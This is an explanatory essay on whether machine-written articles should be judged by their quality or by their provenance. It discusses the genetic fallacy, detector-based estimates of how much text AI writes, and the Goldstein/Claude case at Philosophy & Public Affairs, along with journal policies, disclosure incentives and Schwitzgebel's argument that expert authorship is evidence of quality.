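# Should an article be judged by its quality or by who or what wrote it?

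## The question and the two positions

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to have a large language model (LLM) write an article. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. Some of their articles are good enough to please readers and expert referees, and the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has published one written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's LLM. People disagree about whether an article's origin should count against it.

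Suppose a town raises its bus fares, and a reporter spends two days with the council's accounts and writes an article explaining why. An LLM writes another article from the same accounts in under a minute, and by an unlikely coincidence the two match word for word. The disagreement is over whether the LLM's article deserves a place in the local paper if the reporter's does. Because the articles are identical, an editor who wants to treat them differently needs a reason outside the text.

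In real disputes, objections to an article's quality are harder to separate from objections to its authorship, because many of the machine-written articles that people complain about are also dull or wrong. Someone who complains that such an article is dull may not object to a machine having written it.

### Terms

Provenance means who or what produced a text, and how. Quality means what a reader can assess from the text and the facts it reports: accuracy, argument, originality, interest and style. The two bus-fare articles have the same quality and different provenance.

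"Who wrote it?" can mean who came up with the ideas or who put them into words. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, separate a text's ideas (what its author decided to say, including the claims and their order) from its prose, the words that express them. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Here, "machine-written" means that an LLM chose most of the words, whoever supplied the ideas. "AI-assisted" means that a person chose most of the words and an LLM helped with research, criticism or light editing.

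The border between the two is partly convention. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a set of documents where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a company that makes a leading detector (software that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote), applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. In *Which Hunt?*, the journalist Gina Chua (2026) lists uses of AI from summarising documents to finding logical flaws, and asks where anyone should draw the line. Chua also describes a master's programme in Dublin that avoids the yes-or-no question by setting a permitted level of AI use for each piece of coursework.

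The content view is that readers and editors should judge a text on its quality, whoever or whatever wrote it. The provenance view is that who or what wrote a text rightly affects how people judge it or whether they publish it. Some people who hold the provenance view want a ban, and others want only disclosure, which means telling readers or editors that a machine wrote some or all of the text.

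The newsletter essay *It Doesn't Matter If AI Wrote It* takes the content view, arguing that readers see only the finished page, not the drafts or hours behind it, and value it for its effect on them. Manual do Usuário's *I don't care whether you use ChatGPT to write* adds that human authorship guarantees very little. Its example is a 664-word news item, apparently written by a person, about the price of an unreleased phone. The item gives the price after 457 words, while an AI search tool gave it after 58.

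A reader of the newsletter essay replied that people can feel whether somebody was present in the writing, even if they never think about how it was written. That may be true of many texts, but the claim is about an effect of the words, and a reader would feel the same presence in both bus-fare articles. Supporters of the provenance view need reasons that apply even when the texts are identical.

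### The genetic fallacy and its limit

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the claim. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that an argument generally succeeds or fails on its own merits, not those of its source. Suppose an LLM writes a proof that there is no largest prime number. A reader can check whether each line follows from the ones before it, and learning that a machine wrote the proof doesn't change the answer.

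The content view's best support is that it is a mistake to dismiss an argument solely because of its source. The newsletter TALK2CLAUDE coined the name *argumentum ad machinam* for dismissing an argument solely on the suspicion that an AI produced it. The popular short form is "AI;DR". The newsletter grants that checking a model's output is legitimate, since models get things wrong and invent references.

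That concession matters, because readers check very little of what they read. Scribbr's *What Is the Genetic Fallacy?* notes that someone with little knowledge of a subject does better to trust an expert's claim about it than a layperson's. The reasoning is ordinary probability. Imagine one source that reports council figures correctly 99 times in 100, and another that manages 80. A reader who cannot open the accounts should believe the same sentence more firmly when it comes from the better source. Once the reader has opened the accounts and checked the figure completely, the source has nothing left to add:

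P(claim is true | check and source) = P(claim is true | check)

The charge of genetic fallacy is strongest when the whole case is on the page, as in a proof. It is much weaker against a reader who doubts a quotation or an account of what happened at a meeting. An article usually contains both reasoning that readers can check on the page and claims that they can't. In the bus-fare example, someone comparing the two articles would know that they were equally accurate. Actual readers see only one article, so knowing who or what wrote it can be informative.

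The fallacy also concerns only whether to believe a claim. Editors, teachers and prize juries make other decisions about a text, and its origin may matter to those decisions even when every sentence is true.

### Five reasons why provenance might matter

Who or what wrote an article can be evidence of its quality. Someone buying a used car asks who drove it because they cannot take the engine apart. The previous owner is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for one that is hard to check. An editor with a pile of unread submissions can use machine authorship in the same way.

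Who wrote an article can matter because telling somebody something can involve vouching for it. A neighbour who says that a plumber did good work on her boiler is giving testimony, a statement on her own word that the listener can ask her to defend. A machine can produce the same sentence, and the plumber may be good, but the machine has no boiler and so has no such experience to report. A version of this idea is behind the rule on machine-written text at the web forum LessWrong.

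The question also involves who answers for errors. A text's guarantor is a named person who vouches for it and bears the consequences if it is wrong, whether or not that person wrote it. An electrician takes on a similar responsibility by signing the certificate for a rewired house. One journal's policy, quoted in Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT*, denies LLMs a byline because machines "do not have the ability to accept responsibility".

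Sometimes people admire a text partly as an achievement, so it matters to them who or what wrote it. Chua observes that concert-goers feel cheated when they learn that the singer was lip-syncing, even though the sound was the same. Forged paintings raise the same puzzle in the philosophy of art.

Finally, machine authorship can change the institutions that handle texts by increasing the volume of text, changing incentives and making credentials worth less. LLMs have made text much easier to produce, and *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) points out that businesses have a clear incentive to mass-produce reviews without disclosing their origin. Diners then learn less even from honest reviews. Credentials similarly become less informative when someone else does the work, as when a driving instructor takes the test for a pupil.

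Now suppose that machine text became reliably as good as the best human text. Machine authorship would no longer be evidence of poor quality, and might even count in an article's favor. But if only the best machine articles reached that level while most stayed poor, the editor with the unread pile would still learn something from knowing which ones a machine wrote.

The other reasons for judging an article by its source would still hold if machines wrote better prose, though several of them justify less than a ban. A machine would still have no boiler of its own to tell readers about. But a person who has read a machine-written text, believes it and can defend it may be able to offer it as their own word, so the point about telling applies most strongly to text that nobody has adopted in this way. Articles would also still need a guarantor, but any competent person willing to take the blame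 can be one without writing a sentence. Achievement would matter as much as ever where readers care about what somebody did, as in a memoir, though it never mattered much for timetables.

Some of the effects on institutions would remain even if machine text were good. An examiner still learns nothing about a student from a perfect essay written by a machine. A journal whose referees can read 300 papers a year gains little from receiving 3,000 good ones, although each would do less harm than a bad one. Better machine text would also probably strengthen the incentives to use it, which are already visible. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used a detector to score 995,629 posts on the professional network LinkedIn from 0 to 1 for AI involvement. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 rise in the score was associated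 with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten features of the posts, chiefly greater length and fewer links, accounted for 92% of that association. Authors whose AI use rose over the period also posted 10.7% more often in its second half, compared with 4.5% more for authors whose use fell. These findings don't establish cause, since people who decide to take LinkedIn seriously may start posting more and using AI at the same time.

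### How much machine-written text there is, and how good it is

Estimates of the amount of AI-generated text vary with what the researchers counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After correcting for the detectors' errors, it estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, including some AI-assisted text. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and it was close to 30% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. Sites that few well-connected sites link to, such as those of small businesses, account for about four-fifths of the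 increase.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The researchers counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for its errors, which may explain some of the gap. Old pages also lower the figure. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, although only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's notes on method. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found a share of roughly 35% among websites newly published by mid-2025.

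All of these numbers depend on detectors, which have become good. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Machine prose still differs from human prose in ways that software can detect, so the two identical bus-fare articles are still hypothetical. Prose that a model wrote or polished from a person's ideas is harder to spot, and the best models classified it correctly about four times in five. Visokay and colleagues caution that a flag on a single text falls well short of establishing who wrote it.

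How good AI text is depends on the genre and on who is judging. Across the web, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors, contrary to what most US adults believe. With only 33 monthly samples, this is fairly weak evidence that no link exists. They also found that AI pages were much more cheerful than other pages and resembled one another in meaning 33% more. In scholarly work, the experts in *LitReview Arena* (2026) ranked human-written literature reviews above those of AI systems. An LLM judge reversed the order, giving 2,490 points to reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 310 to the human reviews, on a scale computed from head-to-head wins.

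The findings for fiction are different. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports a Villanova University study in which 1,682 people read six short stories and appreciated the AI-generated work more. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes, compete with three LLMs to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared the passages blind. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's passage in 62% of cases. Lay judges preferred the machine's passages in both conditions. The study tested short imitations rather than whole novels, but stronger models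 have appeared since. The expert judges were the writers who had competed, and when they learned whose passages they had chosen, many stopped treating quality as the point of writing and began to talk about process and intention.

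## A philosophy journal publishes an article written mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article under the name of Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong. Claude had written most of it, and the editors knew how Goldstein had produced it. He publicly explained his method on 13 August, and by 24 August the journal had decided to accept no more articles of this kind.

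### The article and the ban

In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Goldstein compared himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest, so both contributed ideas, but Claude wrote most of the text.

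The byline names only Goldstein. Claude appears in the acknowledgements, which the journal puts at the end of the article. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, Goldstein also included a report on how he and Claude had worked. Svensson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, cites an email in which the journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, says Claude is not a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't let authors list an AI system as one. Neither Goldstein nor the journal hid Claude's part, but a reader who looked only at the byline wouldn't know about it.

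Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes Brennan calling it "a reasonable question" whether journals should demand more prominent disclosure when an AI does this much. Brennan added that readers' comments might inform the journal's eventual policy. Goldstein undertook the exercise because he wants to discover new and important truths, and he thinks that people who use AI well discover more of them.

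By late September his post had drawn more than 340 comments, and Svensson describes the commenters as either furious or ecstatic. Some agreed with Goldstein about truth. Others wanted to resign, move to the woods and write slowly with pen and paper. Many critics called the article wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that this problem is not new in philosophy. The criticism is also about quality, so it gives the journal no reason to refuse a better article.

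The ban rests on a different argument. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared the new policy on X. According to the policy, journals spread new knowledge and also identify and credential talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge, but few other ways to credential researchers. This argument would apply even if Goldstein's article were excellent.

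### The case for publishing

In November 2026, Peter Singer asked in Project Syndicate what a journal loses by publishing a brilliant paper that an AI generated. Singer, a moral philosopher, co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which now receives submissions written largely or entirely by LLMs. He was giving his own view, which he and his co-editors are still discussing, and he limits it to philosophy and neighbouring fields.

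Singer thinks journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in a field. Referees help by rejecting papers that are badly written, imprecise, unimportant, weakly argued or unfair to the positions they attack. If the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that a machine-written paper passes, Singer sees no reason to reject it. Someone who claimed to have written the paper would be misrepresenting their achievement, but he points out that this is an objection to hiding how it was written, which disclosure removes.

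Singer therefore wants contributors to state their role. An author wrote the article, a co-author wrote it with other people or with AI, a prompter gave the AI a specific prompt that led to the article, and a corresponding agent only submitted it and corresponded with the editors about revisions. Editors would compare the stated role with the best evidence they have, currently a detector's estimate, and publish both with the article. Goldstein would presumably be a co-author with AI, since he supplied the thesis and developed some of the arguments.

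Singer admits that this works only while detectors stay ahead of software that disguises machine prose, and that richer contributors would have an advantage in an arms race. He replies that a ban has the same weakness. That seems right, because an editor who can't tell which papers a machine wrote can't enforce either rule.

He is less persuasive when he suspects that resistance to his view comes partly from human pride, the kind that once led people to place the Earth at the centre of the universe. Perhaps some of it does, but rejecting an objection because it came from pride would be committing the genetic fallacy in favour of AI.

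The bioethicist Udo Schuklenk reaches a similar position from a more sceptical starting point. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he argues that editors cannot reliably verify whether an AI contributed to a manuscript, and could never verify who else contributed, so they should concentrate on what they can assess. He does not trust the detectors that Singer would use and would instead rely on a guarantor to vouch for the paper. He also draws a comparison with anonymous review, in which referees judge a manuscript without knowing who wrote it.

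Anonymous review shows that philosophers already accept the content view when deciding whether to publish a paper. A referee who doesn't know whether the author is a famous professor or a student has only the argument to judge, and most philosophers think this makes the verdict fairer. But the journal prints the author's name once it publishes the paper, because critics and hiring committees want to know whose work they are reading. Anonymous review is therefore a good reason to keep provenance out of a referee's verdict on quality, but not a reason to omit it from the published article.

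### Do credentials require a ban?

A hiring committee with 300 applications can't read every paper, so it uses journal names as a proxy for ability. An article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is evidence that the applicant can construct an argument that satisfies demanding referees. If Claude might have constructed the argument, the article is weaker evidence. This is true even for applicants who have never used an AI, because the committee can't tell them apart from those who have.

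Honest attribution solves much of the problem. If Goldstein's CV had "co-author with AI" beside the title, a committee could discount the article much as it discounts one with four authors. Committees in the sciences routinely estimate individual shares of joint work. They may do it badly, but nobody proposes to ban joint papers for that reason. Under the journal's own policy, people who work with other researchers count as talented, so the journal already expects readers to work out who did what.

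Singer's journal is also a counterexample to the idea that an article must add to somebody's credentials. It lets authors use a pseudonym if they fear that their ideas will damage their careers or bring death threats. A committee can't credit a person it can't identify, yet the articles still seem worth publishing.

So the argument needs a further premise to support a ban, and one possible premise is that places are scarce. Suppose a journal prints 30 articles a year and receives 40 that are good enough, ten of them machine-written. If it ignores who or what wrote them, some of the ten will probably take places that could have helped a young philosopher get a job. The credential is of no use to the machine. Its article could still find readers on a public archive, whereas the young philosopher gains little from posting a paper there.

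This argument is reasonable for a journal with few places, but weaker for one that can add pages online at little cost. Such a journal could put disclosed machine-written articles in a separate section and keep the 30 places for people. Referees' time would still be limited, and a large increase in submissions would make that a serious problem, but capping submissions would address it more directly than judging who deserves a credential.

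When the journal says that knowledge has other outlets, it also overlooks how journals help readers. Anyone can post a paper, but a journal has two or three experts read it closely and decide whether it is worth other people's time. Machine-written papers on a public archive reach readers without that filter, and readers lose more from its absence as the papers improve.

Another possible premise is that authors won't disclose honestly. Someone prepared to lie to a journal that requires disclosure can also lie to one that forbids AI, so this premise supports a ban less clearly than it may appear to. A ban does have the practical advantage that the editor has to show only that a machine wrote the article, not that the author understated the machine's share. That simpler accusation is also easier to support, since detectors did best on fully machine-written text in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

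The credentialing argument is a strong reason to disclose the machine's contribution where a committee will see it. It is a weaker reason for a ban, and how weak depends on how many articles the journal can publish, how many submissions it gets, and how far it trusts its authors.

### Credit

The journal *Ethics* had announced its own AI policy in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, it covers plagiarism, understood as taking credit for work that isn't one's own. Under the policy, an author commits plagiarism by presenting sentences from an AI tool as their own words, or by asking the tool for objections to a thesis and presenting the list as their own. Authors who include generated content must say which tools they used and how.

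This reasoning supports only a disclosure requirement, because an author who says that Claude wrote a paragraph isn't taking credit for it. How much the author must disclose is less clear. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Daily Nous announcement, first understood the policy to treat every pasted sentence as plagiarism. After reading clarifications in the thread, he concluded that it covered only some cases, and that having a model cut his rough 12-sentence paragraph to four sentences was not one of them. He wanted to comply with the transparency requirement but was still unsure how to interpret it.

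Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, has proposed a test that might help. According to *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026), the test is that writers may ask an LLM to do anything they may ask of a human, other things equal. Writers may ask an assistant to transcribe interviews, object to a thesis, suggest cuts or check facts, so they may ask an LLM to do the same. They may not have an assistant write the whole article without disclosing it. The author remains responsible for errors whether the help came from a human or an LLM.

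The test gives an awkward result for Goldstein, given his own comparison with a supervisor. A supervisor who let a student write most of a paper, published it under his name alone and thanked her at the end would have treated her badly. Van Oosterum's principle applies only with "other things equal", and they may not be equal here, because the student needs the credit for her career and Claude doesn't. But readers also have an interest in the byline, and naming a sole author misleads them in both cases.

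Goldstein couldn't have solved this by adding Claude's name, because Wiley forbids it, so his byline gave readers less information than two names would have. Singer's roles could solve the problem, since they describe what the person did without requiring anyone to decide whether a machine can be an author.

### Responsibility and the senior author

The second reason *Ethics* gives for refusing to consider submissions that an AI has "authored or co-authored" is that AI tools cannot take responsibility. For the same reason, *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors, but it lets human authors use them. The humans are responsible for everything they submit, and they must disclose how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

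The difference between the two rules depends on what "authored" means. If it refers to the names on the byline, the rules largely agree, and an article like Goldstein's might be eligible at *Ethics*. If an AI has authored whatever it mostly wrote, the policy at *Ethics* excludes such an article. An AI's inability to take responsibility isn't enough to justify that exclusion unless no person could take responsibility for the AI's words either.

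Schuklenk's guarantor is meant to answer critics as well as take the blame for mistakes. That means explaining why the argument takes the form it does and recognising when an objection succeeds. Goldstein is well placed to do this, having supplied the thesis and worked on the arguments. Someone who acted only as Singer's corresponding agent might not be, because they could submit a paper on a subject they barely understood and pass the referees' questions to the model. They could be embarrassed if the paper failed, but they couldn't explain what had gone wrong.

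A guarantor therefore answers the responsibility argument only if the journal expects that person to understand the paper. An editor could check this by discussing the paper with the guarantor for half an hour. That would burden a journal with thousands of submissions, but only the few machine-written papers that referees had recommended would need it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), doubts that a person's approval of machine prose can substitute for writing it.

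Another objection comes from Inframethodology (2026), a blog on academic writing, which holds that academic publication mainly serves to expose results to criticism by qualified peers. Authors show how they reached a result so that colleagues who use the same methods can notice mistakes. On this view, the researcher matters as much as the research, because the researcher's methods are what need correcting.

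If a critic shows that an article misrepresents an opponent's position, a human author who made the mistake can read more carefully next time. If Claude made it, Goldstein can correct the article, but the next philosopher to use Claude may get the same misreading. Goldstein can still change his own methods, for instance by checking every attribution against the original text. His report on the process also gives critics more to examine than most human authors provide, since few philosophers describe how they draft their papers. The objection is a good argument for requiring such reports.

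Many sciences in which large teams share authorship have long accepted senior authors who guide a project, set its scope and vouch for it, sometimes without writing any of the paper. Hurshman, Earp and their co-authors argue that a person who directs an LLM can, under certain conditions, have a similar role, even if the LLM drafts the entire text. Fields that accept senior authors should then, they say, either accept these people as authors or change their criteria for authorship.

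Goldstein's comparison with a supervisor is much the same idea, and it has two weak points. First, the people who did the work in a laboratory are also on the byline. Second, a critic who doubts a measurement can ask the researcher who took it, so the senior author needn't be able to defend every detail. Claude can generate an answer to a critic's question, but it can't be held to that answer, so Goldstein has to be able to defend everything himself.

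The analogy's other weak point is specific to philosophy. A biology paper reports experiments done before the writing began, and the senior author may deserve credit for designing them no matter who drafts the paper. A philosophy paper usually has no experiment behind it, only an argument, and philosophers often find out what their argument is by trying to word it. Goldstein said that supervisors write this way "in some fields", and philosophy has not generally been one of them. The analogy still helps to separate cases, because a philosopher who supplies a thesis, rebuilds a weak argument and can defend the result is far more like a senior author than someone who types one prompt and submits the output.

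### What a philosophy paper is for

Goldstein wants philosophy to produce truths, and Singer wants it to produce knowledge and understanding. If that is mainly what philosophy is for, it is hard to see why it should matter who or what wrote a good article. The philosopher Dan Kaufman rejects that premise. In Kaufman (2026), *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, on the blog Leiter Reports, he points out that serious people have disagreed for millennia about every significant philosophical subject, and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He sees no prospect of a "pile of truths" on which the discipline will agree.

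Kaufman thinks philosophy is much closer to literature. A philosopher's work expresses a history, an outlook and a voice, so it matters where the ideas came from and how the philosopher puts them. He also doubts that software without feelings or perceptions can help anyone understand beauty or obligation. And he complains that philosophers in large departments, with perhaps two dozen colleagues to talk to, choose to do philosophy alone with a chatbot.

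Several readers disputed his history. One called the appearance of endless disagreement a selection effect. Philosophers used to argue about whether matter consists of atoms and whether living things need a designer. Once people made lasting progress on such questions, they moved into the sciences, which left philosophy with the ones nobody had settled. Another reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results even when they don't agree on a theory. They learn which objections damage which versions of a view, and which repairs fail. Much of that work is trying many combinations of claim and objection, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become extremely good at it.

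A third reader, who agreed with much of Kaufman's post, made a point that doesn't depend on his view of progress. Even if philosophy does aim at important truths, philosophers may gain something by working them out for themselves, and this could outweigh the efficiency of having a model do it. That is a good reason for philosophers to write their own papers, but a much weaker reason for a journal to reject someone else's paper because a model wrote it.

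Kaufman's own argument does apply to journals, because it concerns what readers get from a paper. Someone who reads philosophy for a distinctive human outlook won't find one in Claude's prose, or will find only what remains of Goldstein's. But journals also publish technical replies in which an outlook is hard to detect, whoever wrote them. Kaufman's standard fits an essay on grief better than a proof in formal logic, and it would exclude many of these replies as well.

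The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has written a related idea into its rules (BJPS 2026). Its October policy describes philosophy as a discipline conducted "by persons, for persons", which aims to cultivate understanding as well as to generate truths. The editors present the policy as precautionary. They expect to revise it as AI and opinions in the discipline change, and meanwhile they assume that a rule that is too strict is less risky than one that is too permissive.

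The precaution makes sense while nobody knows how quickly things will change. A rule that is too strict means some good papers appear late or elsewhere, but with one that is too lax, the journal may publish a good deal of work that no person has thought through, and it can't easily undo that. The case for a strict rule weakens if machine-written papers become much better, because the rule would then keep more good work from the journal's readers every year.

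If the aim is understanding, the case against machine-written papers is harder to make. A reader can understand free will better from a clear machine-written article than from a muddled human one, so a paper can be "for persons" without being "by persons". The editors might reply that the author's understanding matters too, and that publication should mean at least one human has worked the problem through. A guarantor who can defend the whole argument would meet some of that demand, though perhaps not all of it, since following a solution is easier than finding one.

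To protect authors' confidentiality, the policy also bars referees and editors from sharing a submitted manuscript with an AI, specifically including Pangram. The journal therefore can't use the check that Singer's proposal depends on, and has to trust its authors' reports more.

### Whether authors disclose

That trust may be misplaced, although the evidence is mostly indirect. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, and he finds that the share is growing. He notes that the figure varies with the detector and with how many false alarms one accepts. The estimate doesn't measure concealment, since some authors may have disclosed their use of AI or used too little to need to. Still, if about one philosophy paper in eight involves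 AI, Goldstein's article was unusual mainly for its openness and for how much of it Claude wrote. Svensson similarly observes that readers know a machine wrote his article, which is more than they know about much of what they read.

Michele Loi's *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) describes a contradiction in academic publishing, where authors are asked to disclose AI assistance but doing so damages their reputations. The damage is greatest when the assistance was substantial, so authors who relied most on AI have the strongest reason to hide it. Loi proposes a separate venue where disclosure is compulsory and a paper's standing doesn't depend on the usual prestige. Loi doesn't count how many authors stay silent to protect their reputations, but Goldstein's experience fits the argument. He disclosed more than the rules on bylines allowed for, and received hundreds of comments,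 many of them angry. An associate professor can survive that more easily than a graduate student looking for a first job.

A small calculation shows how the rules affect the choice. Let V be what an author gains from publishing a machine-written paper as their own, C what they lose if someone finds out, q the chance of that happening, and D what the paper is worth to them if they disclose. Ignoring the chance of rejection, concealment pays when

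(1 − q)V − qC > D

Suppose an undetected paper is worth 10 to its author (V), an author who is caught loses 30 (C), and the chance of being caught is one in five (q). Concealment is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Under a ban, a disclosed paper is worth nothing at that journal, so a purely self-interested author hides the machine's part. If the journal accepts disclosed papers and readers give them even modest credit, so that their value to the author (D) is 3, the same author does better by disclosing. A ban could still reduce the number of machine-written papers by persuading some people to write their own. And if committees treat disclosed papers as worthless, D falls to zero and the author has no more reason to disclose than under a ban.

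Raising C or q would help under either rule, but a journal has limited control over both. A signed statement does little by itself, since an author who has used Claude can sign it as easily as one who hasn't. Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026) examines what the people who make rules like the *Ethics* policy stand to gain from them. A commenter there thought this conceded too much, and that disclosure requirements had problems even if the editors' motives were pure.

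D is also largely outside a single journal's control, because it depends on how committees across the profession treat a disclosed paper. Editors will soon be able to discuss this together. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that the Marc Sanders Foundation is funding a conference at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027, in the hope that philosophy will develop a coordinated response. The editors-in-chief of *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* are among those who have said their journals will be represented.

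## When authorship is evidence: philosophy papers and mathematical proofs

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued that journals have a reason to reject machine-written papers that is separate from credentials or credit. Knowing that an expert wrote a text, he argued, gives readers evidence that it deserves their attention. This argument treats authorship as a proxy for quality, so it is weaker when readers can check quality directly. Philosophers usually can't do that very well, but mathematicians sometimes can, and in 2026 they had two famous machine-made results to check.

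### Schwitzgebel's argument

A philosophy paper presents evidence for a view. Someone with unlimited time and expertise could judge that evidence without considering the author, and in the extracts from his post on Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But philosophers have more to read than they can manage, and they start to miss nuances even slightly outside their own speciality. They therefore need what he calls "evidence about evidence", or signs that a paper's reasoning is good. These signs include an expert's authorship and publication in *Ethics*, which shows that several experts with demanding standards approved the paper.

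Schwitzgebel thinks authorship is evidence because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Someone who has worked on promises for 20 years will write that Ann "released" Bob from his promise, not that the promise "was cancelled", because only the person who received a promise can free the other from it. He expects an LLM's wording to be less sensitive to such distinctions.

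Schwitzgebel thinks it would be risky for her to let an LLM write the draft and correct it afterwards, for two reasons. It is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page, whereas a writer facing a blank space has to search for the right one. And because experts don't know everything that guides their own choices, they can't check a draft against all of it. The expert on promises might read "was cancelled", see nothing false in it and move on. A guarantor who can defend every claim in a paper may still have approved wording that they would never have chosen.

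Mills adds in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* that people who write about something they don't understand soon give themselves away. An LLM removes that warning, because its prose is fluent whether or not the user understands the subject.

One commenter on Daily Nous said that before AI, they assumed a difficult passage would eventually make sense and be worth the struggle. They had no such confidence in difficult passages from Claude. A hard paragraph might take 20 minutes to work out, and the reader has to decide whether to try before knowing if it makes sense. Daniel Kodsi, quoted in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, holds that what matters first is whether writing is true, useful, illuminating or worth reading. Schwitzgebel could agree and still want to know who wrote the paragraph, because he has to decide whether to read it.

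He says his point would hold even if the human and machine texts were identical. As with the two bus-fare articles, that is true only for a reader who has just one of the texts and can't fully assess it. If the reader then learned that an expert had independently written the same words, the machine's text would deserve as much trust as the expert's.

The weakest premise is that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". Another commenter thought both halves were open to challenge, and the second may not stay true. If a model's choice of words became more sensitive than the expert's, approving its draft would lose nothing, and her corrections might make it worse. Schwitzgebel objects to philosophers having LLMs produce their sentences, but he isn't calling for them to stop using LLMs altogether.

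### How much authorship tells a reader

An example with invented numbers gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that 30% of papers by experts and 10% of machine-written papers are sound. Suppose also that a reader who skims the papers accepts 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, whoever wrote them.

Of 1,000 expert papers, 300 are sound, and 240 of those pass the quick read. Of the 700 unsound ones, 210 also pass, so 53% of the 450 passing papers are sound. Of 1,000 machine papers, 80 sound ones and 270 unsound ones pass, so only 23% of the passing papers are sound. To find ten sound papers, a reader must work through about 19 passing papers if experts wrote them, and about 44 if machines did.

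If s is the share of papers that are sound, a the share of sound papers that pass and b the share of unsound papers that pass, then

P(sound | passes) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

A better check changes a and b. The table adds a near-decisive check and an intermediate one, which is a guess at what careful refereeing might achieve.

| Check | Sound papers that pass | Unsound papers that pass | Passing expert papers that are sound | Passing machine papers that are sound |
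|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 80% | 30% | 53% | 23% |
| Careful refereeing | 60% | 5% | 84% | 57% |
| Near-decisive check | 99% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

With the near-decisive check, a reader gains almost nothing by asking who wrote the paper. Careful refereeing makes both kinds of paper much more trustworthy, but it narrows the gap between them only from 30 percentage points to 27. The gap persists because each check multiplies both papers' odds of being sound by the same number. Before any check, those odds are 3 to 7 for an expert's paper and 1 to 9 for a machine's, so the expert's odds are nearly four times better, and they stay that way after each check. This advantage stops mattering only when both papers are almost certainly sound.

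The example assumes that a quick read catches errors equally well in both kinds of paper. If bad arguments look more convincing in machine prose than in human prose, so that half the unsound machine papers pass, the 23% falls to 15%. The starting figures matter more, since they account for the whole gap between 53% and 23%.

"Machine-written" is also a crude category, because a paper made the way Goldstein made his is surely more likely to be sound than one made from a single prompt. A reader who knows how a person and a model divided the work can start from a better figure than 10%.

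### When a journal has already checked

Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that knowing a human wrote an unpublished paper he finds online helps him decide whether to read it. But if *Ethics* has published the paper, he already has such strong evidence that it is worth reading that he no longer cares much who wrote it. He concluded that the argument's implications for journals are "at best unclear".

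A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician disagreed, because published papers vary dramatically in quality, even at some of the top journals. The author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees or editors, so the author's judgement adds something to theirs. Grumpy Logician would rather read a philosopher he respects than a random paper on the same topic in the same journal. Miller said he would too, but he was less sure about choosing between an AI's paper and one by a human whose work he didn't know.

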